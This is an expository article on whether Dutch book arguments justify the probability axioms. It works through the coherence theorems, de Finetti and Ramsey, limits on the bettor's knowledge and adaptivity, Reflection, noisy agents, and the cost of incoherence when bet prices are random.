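# Do Dutch book arguments justify the probability axioms when someone else chooses the bets?

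## What is a Dutch book, and how is it supposed to justify the probability axioms?

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds individually acceptable but that together lose the agent money in every possible case. Dutch book arguments conclude from the possibility of such losses that a rational agent's degrees of belief obey the axioms of probability, a view philosophers call probabilism. Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy developed the idea independently in the late 1920s, and it is still the most famous defence of probabilism. A closely related idea in economics is arbitrage, a riskless profit from a difference in prices.

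A "book" is a collection of bets bought and sold. Nobody seems to know why it is called "Dutch". The philosopher Alan Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, mentions a speculative story about canny 17th-century Dutch merchants, and finds the phrase in print by 1955. He also warns that the word "bookie" can be confusing, because a racetrack bookie posts the odds, while the "bookie" in the philosophical literature usually picks bets against odds posted by someone else, the agent. "Bettor" is a less confusing word for the person who picks the bets.

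### Credences and prices

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, given as a number: 0.5 that a coin will land heads, say, or 0.95 that the train will run. Write c(X) for an agent's credence in X. The axioms in question are these three:

1. Non-negativity: c(X) ≥ 0 for every proposition X.
2. Normalization: c(T) = 1 for every tautology T, such as "it will rain or it will not rain".
3. Finite additivity: c(X or Y) = c(X) + c(Y) whenever X and Y cannot both be true.

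Credences are coherent if they obey all three axioms and incoherent otherwise. According to Hájek, Dutch book arguments must assume that beliefs come as numbers, and that an agent with credences in X and in Y also has one in "X or Y".

Since "A or not-A" is a tautology, the axioms require the credences in A and not-A to add up to 1. An agent with credence 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A is therefore incoherent, whatever else it believes. If its credence in "A or not-A" is 1, it violates additivity, and if that credence is anything else, it violates normalization.

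To connect credences with money, we need a unit bet, a ticket that pays 1 if a proposition is true and 0 otherwise. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* values this ticket by its expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are. For an agent with credence x in the proposition, this is x·1 + (1 − x)·0 = x. So x is the agent's fair price, the most it should pay for the ticket and the least it should accept for selling one. The textbook compares measuring a credence to weighing an object. We offer the ticket at different prices until the agent is indifferent between buying and selling, and that price gives us the credence. The payoff of 1 serves as the unit of measurement, like the standard kilogram.

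The agent with credences 0.6 and 0.5 will therefore pay 0.60 for a ticket on A and 0.50 for a ticket on not-A. Suppose a bettor sells the agent both tickets.

| Case | Paid for both tickets | Ticket on A returns | Ticket on not-A returns | Agent's net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | −1.10 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.10 |
| A is false | −1.10 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.10 |

The agent has spent 1.10 on a pair of tickets that return exactly 1.00, though neither purchase looked bad to it on its own. Buying a ticket on not-A for 0.50 has the same effect on the agent's wealth as selling a ticket on A for 0.50, since both lose 0.50 if A is true and gain 0.50 if A is false. The agent has therefore lost 0.10 by, in effect, buying a ticket on A at 0.60 and selling the same ticket at 0.50. The loss grows with the stakes, so tickets that pay 1,000 would cost the agent 100.

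### A book against each violation

The Dutch book theorem states that if an agent's fair prices violate the axioms, some set of bets at those prices makes the agent lose in every possible case. The proof shows how to construct such a set for each axiom, and the constructions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* use only addition.

Suppose the agent violates non-negativity by having credence −0.20 in some proposition N. It will then sell a ticket on N for −0.20, which means paying the bettor 0.20 to take it, and the bettor accepts.

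| Case | Agent receives for the ticket | Agent pays out on it | Agent's net |
|---|---|---|---|
| N is true | −0.20 | −1.00 | −1.20 |
| N is false | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |

*Normalization.* A ticket on a tautology T always pays 1. An agent whose price is below 1 will sell the ticket for less than it pays out, and an agent whose price is above 1 will buy it for more than it pays out.

| Credence in T | What the agent does | Price | Ticket | Agent's net |
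|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | sells to the bettor | +0.90 | −1.00 | −0.10 |
| 1.20 | buys from the bettor | −1.20 | +1.00 | −0.20 |

A Dutch book against an agent who violates finite additivity takes three bets. Suppose P and Q are incompatible, and the agent has credence 0.4 in P, 0.2 in Q and 0.5 in "P or Q" (the numbers are from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*). The bettor sells the agent a ticket on P for 0.40 and a ticket on Q for 0.20, and buys from it a ticket on "P or Q" for 0.50. The agent loses 0.10 whatever happens, because anything it wins on the first two tickets it owes on the third.

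| Case | Balance of the three prices | Tickets on P and Q return | Agent pays out on "P or Q" | Agent's net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P is true | −0.10 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.10 |
| Q is true | −0.10 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.10 |
| Neither is true | −0.10 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |

There is no row in which P and Q are both true, because they are incompatible. That is why the payouts always cancel.

If the separate credences add up to too little, the bettor reverses every bet. If they are still 0.4 and 0.2 but the credence in "P or Q" is 0.7, the bettor buys the two separate tickets from the agent for 0.60 in total and sells it the ticket on "P or Q" for 0.70. The agent again loses 0.10 in all three cases. In either direction, the loss per unit of stake is the gap between c(P or Q) and c(P) + c(Q). The two-ticket book against the agent with credences 0.6 and 0.5 is a special case, with A for P, not-A for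 Q, and a credence of 1 in "A or not-A". The third ticket then sells for 1 and pays 1, so the bettor can leave it out.

Another method, which *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* credits to de Finetti, treats all the axioms at once. We plot the agent's two credences as a point, here (0.6, 0.5). We also plot each possible case, using 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one, so the cases are (1, 0) if A is true and (0, 1) if it is false. The coherent credences are the points on the line between these two cases, because those points are the cases' weighted averages. The point (0.6, 0.5) lies off the line, and the nearest point on it is (0.55, 0.45). The difference, (0.05, 0.05), gives a Dutch book in which the bettor sells the agent bets with equal stakes on A and on not-A. Multiplying the stakes by twenty gives the two unit bets from before. The same construction works for any finite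 number of propositions, so anybody who knows an agent's incoherent credences can compute a book against the agent.

### Why coherent credences are safe

The argument would give no reason to obey the axioms if agents who obey them were also open to Dutch books. It therefore also needs the converse Dutch book theorem, which Kemeny and Lehman proved independently in 1955: if an agent's fair prices obey the axioms, then no finite set of bets at those prices loses in every possible case.

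The proof takes expectations. Let the agent bet on X at the price c(X) with stake S, where a positive S means that it buys and a negative S that it sells. It gains S(1 − c(X)) if X is true, and −S·c(X) if X is false. A coherent agent has credence 1 − c(X) in not-X, so its expected gain is

c(X)·S(1 − c(X)) − (1 − c(X))·S·c(X) = 0.

Every bet at a fair price therefore has expectation zero, and so does every package of such bets, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. If a package lost at least 0.01 in every case, its expectation would be an average of those losses and could not be zero. So no such package exists. The expectation is an average because the axioms guarantee that the weights are never negative and sum to 1 over the possible cases.

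For example, suppose an agent has credences of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in not-A, and the bettor picks stakes S on A and R on not-A. The agent's gain is 0.4(S − R) if A is true and −0.6(S − R) if A is false. If S and R differ, the agent gains in one case and loses in the other. If they are equal, it breaks even in both. The result also holds for an agent that accepts bets at better than its fair price, since these only raise its expected gain.

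The theorem requires the list of "possible cases" to match the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "nothing is both red and green all over", which is a necessary truth but not a tautology of propositional logic. An agent could therefore doubt it without violating normalization as stated above, and would then be selling tickets that are bound to pay. The usual fix is to require credence 1 in all necessary truths.

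Coherence rules out only a loss in *every* case. An agent with credence 0 in something possible will give away a ticket on it for nothing, and can then lose but never win. Maggis (2023), in *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions*, points out that coherence is weaker in this respect than the no-arbitrage condition of finance, which rules out these deals. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* states the converse theorem in a stronger form that would also exclude such deals, but that form is correct only for agents with positive credence in every possible case.

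### What Ramsey and de Finetti claimed

Ramsey's "Truth and Probability", written in 1926 and published posthumously in 1931, mentions Dutch books only in passing. He noted that someone who violates the laws of probability could have a book made against him, and that obeying them prevents this by keeping the odds one accepts consistent. There is no record that he proved the second claim. He put most of his effort into measuring belief through preferences and choices, and he saw betting as the clearest example of something people do all the time, since going to the station, he wrote, is a bet that the train will run.

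De Finetti made the Dutch book central to his argument for the probability axioms. His 1931 Italian paper, which Maggis translates in part, begins with the worry that the terms on which a person accepts a bet might reflect a love or fear of risk rather than the person's beliefs. He concedes this for a single bet, but then imagines someone who has to run a betting counter and take any bet on given events, in either direction, on the same terms. This person must respect certain restrictions, which turn out to be the theorems of probability. Anyone who violates them is incoherent and will surely lose to an opponent who knows how to exploit the mistake.

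Most later writers cite de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937), which identifies degrees of belief with betting rates. Skyrms's *Coherence* retells this version with a contract that pays a pound of gold if a proposition is true. Your personal probability for the proposition is what the contract is worth to you, and your probabilities are coherent if no opponent could make a Dutch book against you with finitely many bets.

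*The subjective theory*, a book chapter on Ramsey and de Finetti, describes a betting procedure in which the other party chooses the stake. Mr B names a rate q for an event. Ms A then chooses the stake S, which may be positive or negative, and Mr B pays her qS in exchange for S if the event occurs. Mr B must not know the sign of S when he names q, so that he has no reason to shade the rate in his own favour. He would name a low rate if he knew he was going to be the buyer and a high one if he knew he was going to be the seller.

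Ramsey and de Finetti disagreed about what the stakes of the bets should be. De Finetti, at least early on, used small amounts of money. Ramsey objected that people can't be bothered with trifles, and he wanted stakes in utility, a measure of how much the agent values an outcome. *The subjective theory* sides with de Finetti because his method can be carried out in practice. De Finetti used to collect betting rates on Italian football matches from his students and the porter.

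### The argument in numbered premises

The theorems are mathematical, so by themselves they imply nothing about what anyone should believe. To reach probabilism, we have to add premises about agents and bettors. The version below expands Hájek's by adding the converse theorem, as he recommends, and by making explicit an assumption about packages of bets. The label "[bettor]" marks premises about the person choosing the bets.

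1. An agent with credence p in X finds it acceptable to buy or to sell a unit bet on X at price p, whichever of the two the other party asks for. (bettor)
2. If an agent finds each of several bets acceptable at its price, it finds them acceptable together at the sum of the prices.
3. If an agent's credences violate the probability axioms, there is a finite set of bets at the corresponding prices that loses in every possible case.
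4. If there is such a set, the agent is open to a sure loss at the hands of a bettor. (bettor)
5. If an agent's credences obey the axioms, there is no such set.
6. An agent that is open to a sure loss of this kind, when other credences would have spared it, is irrational.

Therefore an agent whose credences violate the probability axioms is irrational.

Hájek uses "irrational" in an idealized sense. He has in mind an agent that sees every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it could in principle discover the fault in its credences by reasoning alone. He also distinguishes the conclusion above from a stronger one, that the agent is irrational *as a believer* and not merely imprudent with money. Probabilists presumably want the stronger conclusion, and whether a sure loss can support it depends on the sixth premise.

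In the first premise, the agent's prices track its credences because someone else, the bettor, will decide whether it buys or sells. The bettor has a larger role in the fourth premise. The third premise is only that some set of the bets the agent would accept guarantees it a loss, so someone has to pick out that set and choose the right direction for each bet. If the agent has credences 0.6 and 0.5 and the book calls for selling it the two tickets, a bettor who bought them from the agent instead would pay 1.10 and collect 1.00, so the bettor would take the sure loss.

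## What may the bettor know, and may it change its offers as it goes?

The bettor has to know something about the agent's credences to pick the losing set of bets. It might know them before the betting starts, see them in prices the agent posts, or infer them from the offers the agent accepts and refuses. A bettor is adaptive if its offers depend on the agent's credences in any of these ways. The argument needs some limit on what this bettor may know, because a bettor who knows enough can take money from any agent, coherent or not.

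*Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst 2024) describes three betting arrangements, which differ in who names the prices and whether the bettor can react.

1. *Posted prices.* The agent posts a price for a ticket on every proposition, like a casino sportsbook, except that the bettor may either buy or sell at each price. The bettor sees the prices before it chooses its bets.
2. *Responsive offers.* The agent posts nothing. The bettor proposes a ticket and a price, and the agent accepts whenever its expected gain is at least zero. The bettor's next offer can depend on the answer.
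3. *Fixed offers.* The bettor writes down its whole list of offers before the betting starts. The tickets can be as complicated as it likes, and it can plan some for today and others for tomorrow, but nothing the agent does will change the list.

In each arrangement the agent acts on its credences, and both parties know this. Otherwise, an agent could avoid the Dutch book by posting prices that differ from its credences. Zollman and Dorst imagine someone with credence 0.75 in heads and 0.75 in tails, who would pay 1.50 for two tickets, one on each outcome, that together return 1. She might divide each credence by their sum and post two harmless prices of 0.50. If she does this only when a bettor is around, her credences are still incoherent and she has only hidden that. If she does it every time she acts, her real credences are 0.50 and 0.50, and the 0.75s are just numbers she uses to calculate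 them.

An adaptive bettor can still make fixed offers. If it knows the agent's credences in advance, it can write a list of offers to fit them. "Fixed" means only that the offers don't change in response to the agent's answers.

### Evidence the agent lacks

Suppose a fair coin has landed heads, and the bettor has seen it but the agent has not. The bettor buys a ticket on heads from the agent for 0.50 and collects 1. The agent was certain to lose, even though there was nothing wrong with its credence of 0.5. Dutch book arguments therefore usually include a rule that the bettor may not know more than the agent.

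Zollman and Dorst think the rule should limit the bettor's evidence rather than its knowledge, so that the bettor may have no evidence that the agent lacks. An agent might be looking at a coin that has landed heads and still leave its credence in heads at 0.5. This agent doesn't know that the coin landed heads, but it would be strange to stop the bettor from looking at the coin too, since the agent has the evidence and has failed to use it.

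Two parties can have the same evidence but differ in how much they can work out from it. A comment under the LessWrong post *Dutch Books and Decision Theory* shows how hard this can be. In its example, a seller offers tickets on n statements of the form "p and not-q and r". Each ticket costs 1 and pays n + 1 if its statement is true. If at least one of the statements is true in every possible case, someone who buys all the tickets for n gets back at least n + 1, and the seller has a sure loss. Otherwise, there is a case in which the buyer loses everything. So to know whether this is a Dutch book against the seller, one has to know whether "at least one of these statements is true" is a tautology.

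With three letters this is easy. There are eight statements of this form, one for each row of the truth table, and exactly one must be true. An agent with credence 1/9 in each will sell unit bets on all eight for 8/9 in total and must then pay out 1. But with fifty letters, the truth table has more than a thousand trillion rows. The general problem is NP-hard, which roughly means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly.

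Zollman and Dorst don't think we learn much about an agent with limited computing power when a bettor with unlimited computing power can make a book against it. They would hold the bettor to the agent's limits, so long as those limits are not themselves a form of irrationality, and they require that the agent was in a position to foresee the loss. Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, also judges sure losses from the agent's perspective, but his example involves no hard computation. Someone has credence 0.2 that Hesperus is Phosphorus (two old names for Venus) and buys a ticket against it for 0.80. The ticket loses in every possible case, because Hesperus could not have been anything but Phosphorus, but as far as the buyer can tell, it could win. Rescorla does not count this as a sure loss.

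The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if incoherence is bad because it is a kind of inconsistency, then what the bettor knows is irrelevant. Whether a set of beliefs is consistent doesn't depend on what anybody knows about it. This seems right, but if the bettor may know more than the agent, a Dutch book can count against an agent that couldn't have spotted the problem. The argument would then apply even to a careful mathematician who has credence 0.9 in a theorem that nobody has proved yet. This problem doesn't arise for Hájek's idealized agent, which sees every logical consequence of its beliefs, since no bettor could know more logic than it does.

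### A bettor with a list of credences

In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani (2015) imagines a bettor with a spreadsheet that lists the agent's claims and the agent's credence in each. The bettor has no other information about the world, because whether credences are coherent should depend on the credences alone. Her agent Alan has credence 0.6 that all whales are mammals and 0.5 that not all of them are, and the bettor can sell him bets on both claims without knowing anything about whales.

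The bettor can refresh the spreadsheet as time passes, but it can't see later entries in advance. Mahtani argues that otherwise anyone who learns anything would be open to a sure loss. Suppose an agent's credence that rain will cancel the cricket is 0.50 in the morning and rises to 0.75 by lunchtime, after the agent sees storm clouds. A bettor who knew in the morning that this would happen could buy a ticket on cancellation for 0.50 and sell it back at lunch for 0.75. The agent would lose 0.25 just because it responded to new evidence. The evidence rule also excludes such a bettor, since the agent didn't know in the morning what it would believe at lunch.

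A bettor who knows only the spreadsheet of the agent's credences may still know too much. Mahtani's Charlotte has credence 0.75 that London is a capital city, but she isn't certain what her own credence is. She has credence 0.8 in the claim "my credence that London is a capital city is 0.75". The bettor can see from another line of the spreadsheet that this claim is true, so it buys a ticket on the claim from her for 0.80, and she has to pay out 1. If the bettor may use this knowledge, anyone who is less than certain of her own credences is incoherent. Mahtani finds this excessive, because a coherent person can be unsure of other facts about herself, such as her blood group or whether she is in love.

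She proposes hiding from the bettor what the words in the first column mean, apart from logical words like "not" and "all". Alan still loses, because exactly one of his two tickets pays, whatever "whales" and "mammals" mean. Charlotte is safe, because the bettor can no longer tell that the claim about her credence is true. Rescorla objects that people bet on propositions, not uninterpreted sentences, so what the sentence could have meant doesn't affect what the bet pays. The Stanford Encyclopedia also reports Joel Pust's objection that Mahtani's notion of logical form is too narrow, and that Charlotte would lose on a better one. Nobody in this dispute doubts that the bettor can beat Alan, who is the kind of agent that matters for the probability axioms.

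### Finding the prices with test offers

If the bettor has the spreadsheet, it can write down both of its offers to the agent with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A in advance. According to Zollman and Dorst, every Dutch book against credences held at a single time works with fixed offers.

The bettor doesn't need exact numbers either. If it knows only that the agent's credence in A is at least 0.58 and its credence in not-A is at least 0.47, it can offer tickets at those two prices. The agent accepts both and pays 1.05 for a pair that returns 1. But a bettor that knows nothing about the credences might offer both tickets at 0.55. An agent with credences of exactly 0.58 and 0.47 would buy the ticket on A and refuse the other, and the bettor would lose 0.45 if A were true.

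If the bettor can react to the agent's answers, it can find out the agent's credences at very little cost. Suppose it offers tickets that pay only 0.01, each sold for a hundredth of the price of a unit bet. It starts with a ticket on A at a unit price of 0.50. If the agent accepts, its credence in A is at least 0.50, and if it refuses, its credence is lower. The bettor then sets each new unit price at the midpoint of the remaining range, and it does the same for not-A.

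| Offer | Unit price on A | Answer | Unit price on not-A | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 | accepts | 0.5000 | accepts |
| 2 | 0.7500 | refuses | 0.7500 | refuses |
| 3 | 0.6250 | refuses | 0.6250 | refuses |
| 4 | 0.5625 | accepts | 0.5625 | refuses |
| 5 | 0.5938 | accepts | 0.5313 | refuses |
| 6 | 0.6094 | refuses | 0.5156 | refuses |
| 7 | 0.6016 | refuses | 0.5078 | refuses |

Seven halvings shrink an interval of length 1 to 1/128, or about 0.008. The bettor now knows that the credence in A lies between 0.5938 and 0.6016, and the credence in not-A between 0.5000 and 0.5078. It uses the lower ends of these intervals as prices, and sells the agent a ticket on A for about 59.38 and a ticket on not-A for 50.00. Whichever one wins pays the agent 100. The bettor makes about 9.38, a little less than the 10 it could have made if it had known the exact credences.

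The tests cost the bettor almost nothing. The agent bought four of the small tickets, three on A and one on not-A, for about 0.022 in total. If A is true, the bettor pays out 0.03 and loses about 0.008, and if A is false, it pays out 0.01 and gains about 0.012. Even if the agent had accepted all fourteen offers, the bettor would have paid out at most 0.07, because A and not-A can't both be true. The bettor can always make the final book large enough to cover that amount.

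If the upper ends of the two intervals had added up to less than 1, the bettor would have bought both tickets instead of selling them. If 1 had fallen between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends, the bettor would have needed more tests. Seven offers on each proposition are enough to exploit any gap between the sum of the credences and 1 that is larger than 2/128, or about 0.016, and eleven are enough for a gap of 0.001. If the credences are coherent, the bettor can keep halving the intervals forever without finding a Dutch book.

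This bettor follows the evidence rule, because it learned everything from the agent's own answers. The calculation assumes a myopic agent, one that judges each offer alone. An agent that foresees what the tests are for might refuse some of them, as a later section discusses. If the agent is myopic, reacting to its answers only helps the bettor find the book. The credences were flawed from the start, and a bettor with the spreadsheet could have exploited them with two fixed offers.

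### When the agent's price gives away the coin

Reactions matter more in arguments about how credences should change over time. The best-known case is the Reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen defended with a Dutch book in 1984. In Zollman and Dorst's version, it requires your credence in a proposition today to equal the average of the credences you might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely you think each is. If you think you are equally likely to have credence 0.6 or 0.2 in a proposition tomorrow, your credence in it today should be 0.4.

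Most philosophers find Reflection implausible, and an example from David Christensen, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia, shows why. Someone has just taken a drug that will convince him, within the hour, that he can fly. Surely he shouldn't raise his present credence that he can fly. But if his credence is 0.01 now and he knows it will be 0.99 in an hour, a bettor can buy a ticket on his flying from him for 0.01 and sell it back to him later for 0.99. The bettor needs no more evidence than he has, and it can fix both offers in advance. So a bettor can follow the evidence rule and still make a book against someone whose present credences look quite sensible.

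In Zollman and Dorst's main example, an agent who is unsure of her own credences is about to toss a fair coin and has credence 0.5 in heads. She knows that tomorrow she will be certain of heads if the coin landed heads, and will still have credence 0.5 in heads if it landed tails. Her expected credence in heads tomorrow is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so she violates Reflection.

After tails, she can't conclude from her own uncertainty that the coin landed tails, because she doesn't know that she is uncertain. She has credence 0.5 in the possibility that the coin landed heads and she is already sure of it.

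Under posted prices, the bettor buys one ticket on heads from her today for 0.50. If she posts a price of 1 tomorrow, it does nothing. If she posts 0.50, it sells her two tickets on heads for 0.50 each. Under responsive offers, she posts no price, so the bettor has to test her credence with an offer. Today it buys ten tickets on heads from her for 5.00, and tomorrow it offers to sell one back for 0.99. If she accepts, she must be certain of heads, and the bettor stops. If she refuses, it sells her twenty tickets on heads for 10.00, which looks fair to her at credence 0.5.

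The table gives her gains and losses. (The captions in the paper describe the signs the other way round.)

| Arrangement | Coin | She receives today | She pays tomorrow | Tickets she must honour | Her net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posted prices | heads | +0.50 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| Posted prices | tails | +0.50 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Responsive offers | heads | +5.00 | −0.99 | −9.00 | −4.99 |
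| Responsive offers | tails | +5.00 | −10.00 | 0 | −5.00 |

The bettor never looks at the coin, but it can infer the result from her price or her refusal, because both of them know how her credence tomorrow depends on the way the coin lands. By contrast, the agent's answers to the test offers on A and not-A showed only what it believed about A, not whether A was true.

She avoids a sure loss if the bettor must fix its offers in advance. Suppose the bettor buys the single ticket from her today for 0.50 and commits itself to offering her two tickets on heads tomorrow for 1.00, however the coin lands. If it lands tails, she buys them and ends up 0.50 down, as before. If it lands heads, she is certain of heads, so she buys them too, makes 1.00 on them, and ends up 0.50 ahead. To guarantee her a loss, the bettor would have to withhold the second offer after heads.

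No pair of fixed bets can guarantee her a loss. Suppose the bet she accepts today loses her some amount a if the coin lands heads. Since she thinks the coin is fair, the bet must gain her at least a if it lands tails. For her to lose overall on tails, tomorrow's bet must lose her more than a on tails, and at credence 0.5 she will accept such a bet only if it gains her more than a on heads. But then she also accepts it after heads, and comes out ahead. If today's bet loses on tails instead, tomorrow's bet would have to lose on heads, and she never accepts such a bet after heads.

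In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) prove a general result of this kind. They say that you *value* your later credences if, for any decision you might face, you expect to do at least as well by letting your later self decide as by deciding now. A book with fixed offers exists against you if and only if you don't value your later credences. Valuing them rules out such a book because you can always decline to bet, so the bets you choose today have an expected gain of at least zero. You now expect the same of the bets you will choose tomorrow, so the two sets of bets together can't lose in every case. The coin agent values her later credences, because tomorrow she will either have the same credences as today or be certain of the truth.

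Fixed offers are not toothless against changes of belief, though. Zollman and Dorst also describe an "unstable" agent, whose credence in heads likewise goes to 1 after heads and stays at 0.5 after tails, but who always knows what her credences are. If she knows tomorrow that she is at 0.5 and is still unsure about the coin, she must think that the coin might have landed heads without her becoming sure of it. Today she gives that possibility credence 0. The bettor can fix two bets in advance:

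| Case | Her credence today | Today's bet | Tomorrow's bet | Her net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, and she becomes sure of it | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Heads, but she stays unsure | 0 | −100 | +7 | −93 |
| Tails, and she stays unsure | 0.5 | +2 | −3 | −1 |

She expects to gain 0.50 from today's bet because she ignores the middle row. Tomorrow, if she is unsure, she gives credence 0.5 to each of the last two rows and expects to gain 2 from the other bet. If she is sure of heads, that bet pays nothing either way. She accepts both bets and loses at least 1.

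The coin agent could protest that her losses under posted prices and responsive offers shouldn't count against her, because the bettor learns from her behaviour and she doesn't. But if she noticed that she was about to post 0.50, she could infer that the coin had landed tails and change her mind. Zollman and Dorst agree that she should do this, but point out that once she does, she no longer violates Reflection. If she doesn't, the bettor is drawing a conclusion that she could have drawn just as well, and the loss looks like her own fault.

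Dorst and colleagues lean towards fixed offers as the right test, because when the price of a ticket varies with the agent's credence, the bettor is offering different bets in different cases, even if the ticket is the same. Zollman and Dorst leave the matter open. The choice makes little difference for the probability axioms. Fixed offers are enough to expose every violation of them, provided the bettor can fit those offers to the agent's credences, so a defender of probabilism can give up the reactive arrangements and lose only a way of finding out the credences.

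### Noise between belief and action

All of these calculations assume that the agent reliably acts on its credences, but real agents do not. Zollman and Dorst discuss two models from cognitive science of how an agent's actions can depart from its credences. In one, an agent with credence 0.6 acts on 0.6 plus a random error. In the other, the agent draws a few imagined cases at random, each with a 0.6 chance of making the proposition true, and acts on the proportion in which it is true.

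With noise of either kind, a loss is not certain. Suppose the person with credence 0.75 in heads and 0.75 in tails draws four new cases for each ticket and buys it at 0.75 if at least three of them favour it. She buys each ticket about 74% of the time. She buys both, and loses 0.50, about 55% of the time. About 39% of the time she buys just one, and gains 0.25 if it wins. If the coin is fair, her average loss is about 0.37, but she makes a profit roughly one time in five, so this is not a Dutch book.

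Zollman and Dorst don't want to excuse her, since she obviously differs from someone with coherent credences whose choices are equally noisy. Their simplest suggestion is to apply the argument to her underlying credences and ask what would happen if she acted on them without error. They admit that this raises the question of whether the bettor may know the credences themselves or only the noisy choices, which are her only evidence of her credences if she can't observe them directly.

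Noise also changes the verdict on the coin agent. If she might post 0.50 by mistake, posting it no longer proves to her that the coin landed tails, so she can act on her credences and still be uncertain what they are. Rescorla makes a related complaint about van Fraassen's book, which works only if the bettor can read the agent's later credence without error. A bettor who had to guess the coin agent's credence might wrongly think she was sure of heads after the coin had landed tails. The bettor would then make no offer tomorrow, and the agent would keep her 0.50.

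The test offers on A and not-A are fragile in the same way. If the agent with credence 0.6 in A happened to refuse the first ticket at 0.50, the bettor would make its next six offers below 0.50. It would then estimate the credence in A at just under 0.50 and the credence in not-A at just over 0.50, and would find no book. The bettor could make such mistakes rarer by repeating each offer and going with the more common answer, but it still could not be certain that the agent would take both tickets at the end.

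## Do incoherent beliefs cost anything when the offers do not depend on them?

The bettors described so far know roughly what the agent believes and want its money, but few people ever meet such a bettor. In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996), David Christensen reports the usual complaint that no clever bookie both knows Christensen's beliefs and can make him bet on them, so being open to a Dutch book does him no practical harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that an agent can avoid such people or turn down their bets. An agent that thinks the danger is remote seems to have little reason to change its beliefs merely because a sure loss is possible.

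Making the betting compulsory doesn't guarantee that an incoherent agent loses. The encyclopedia describes an attempt by Jackson and Pargetter in which an agent must post prices and let an opponent choose the bets. But the opponent might be generous and pick the side on which the agent is sure to win, and an agent that expected this would do well to post incoherent prices. Or the opponent might miss the Dutch book because finding it takes very complicated logic, as Kennedy and Chihara pointed out in 1979. The agent is certain to lose only if the opponent is also trying to win and makes no mistakes, so the argument has to assume such an opponent.

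Christensen thinks the sure loss matters only as a sign of something wrong with the beliefs, a view discussed in the next section. Another reply is that the losses themselves matter, because we are betting all the time. *Dutch Books and Decision Theory* treats every decision as a forced choice among wagers from an imaginary bookie. The agent has little control over which wagers it gets, and according to the post, the further its beliefs stray from the laws of probability, the more often this bookie will fleece it.

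Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017) gives an example of such a wager. Alice is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If it rains, she loses 1 with the umbrella and 4 without it. If it stays dry, she loses 2 with the umbrella, because it is a nuisance to carry, and nothing without it. Taking it therefore leaves her 3 better off if it rains and 2 worse off if it stays dry, which is equivalent to paying 2 for a ticket that returns 5 if it rains. The ticket's price is 0.40 per unit of payout, so she should take the umbrella if her credence in rain is above 0.40.

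Nobody chose this price to exploit her. If she has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, she takes the umbrella, but she would also take it with coherent credences of 0.55 and 0.45, so her incoherence costs her nothing on this occasion. We need to look at many such choices at different prices to find out whether it costs her anything in the long run.

### Tickets at random prices

Suppose in each round a machine offers the agent a ticket on A and a ticket on not-A. It draws each price uniformly at random between 0 and 1, using no information about the agent. The agent buys a ticket whenever the price is below the agent's credence in the proposition the ticket is on.

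Take one ticket, on a proposition X in which the agent has credence x. Write q for the price. If X is true, each ticket the agent buys gains it 1 − q, and it buys at every price from 0 to x. Its average gain is therefore

∫₀ˣ (1 − q) dq = x − x²/2.

If X is false, it loses the price of every ticket it buys, and its average gain is −x²/2.

An agent with perfect foresight would buy every ticket on a true proposition, for an average gain of 1/2, and no ticket on a false one. Our agent falls short of this by 1/2 − x + x²/2 = (1 − x)²/2 if X is true, and by x²/2 if X is false. In both cases the shortfall is half the squared error, where the error is the distance between the credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false).

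The table shows the average gain per round from both tickets together.

| Credences in A and not-A | Gain if A is true | Gain if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.2950 | 0.1950 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.2975 | 0.1975 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.4900 | −0.3100 |
| Perfect foresight | 0.5000 | 0.5000 |

The agent with credences 0.6 and 0.5 makes money whether or not A is true, but the agent with credences 0.55 and 0.45 makes 0.0025 more in both cases. Incoherence therefore costs the first agent some profit here, but it doesn't cause a loss.

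The two agents act differently only when a ticket on A costs between 0.55 and 0.60, or a ticket on not-A costs between 0.45 and 0.50. The incoherent agent buys these tickets and the coherent one refuses them. Each kind of ticket turns up in one round in twenty, at average prices of 0.575 and 0.475. One ticket of each kind costs 1.05 in total on average and returns 1, so the incoherent agent loses an extra 0.05 one time in twenty, or 0.0025 per round. This loss amounts to a small Dutch book spread over many rounds, although nobody arranged the bets to produce it.

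A bettor who knows the agent's credences can take 0.10 from it in every round, forty times what the incoherence costs when the prices are random. More generally, if the two credences add up to 1 + e, this bettor takes e per round. With random prices, the agent makes an extra purchase of each ticket with probability e/2, and an average pair of these purchases costs e/2 more than it returns, so the incoherence costs e²/4 per round on average.

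| Excess e | Cost with an exploiting bettor | Cost with random prices | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0625 | 8 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0025 | 40 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.000025 | 400 |

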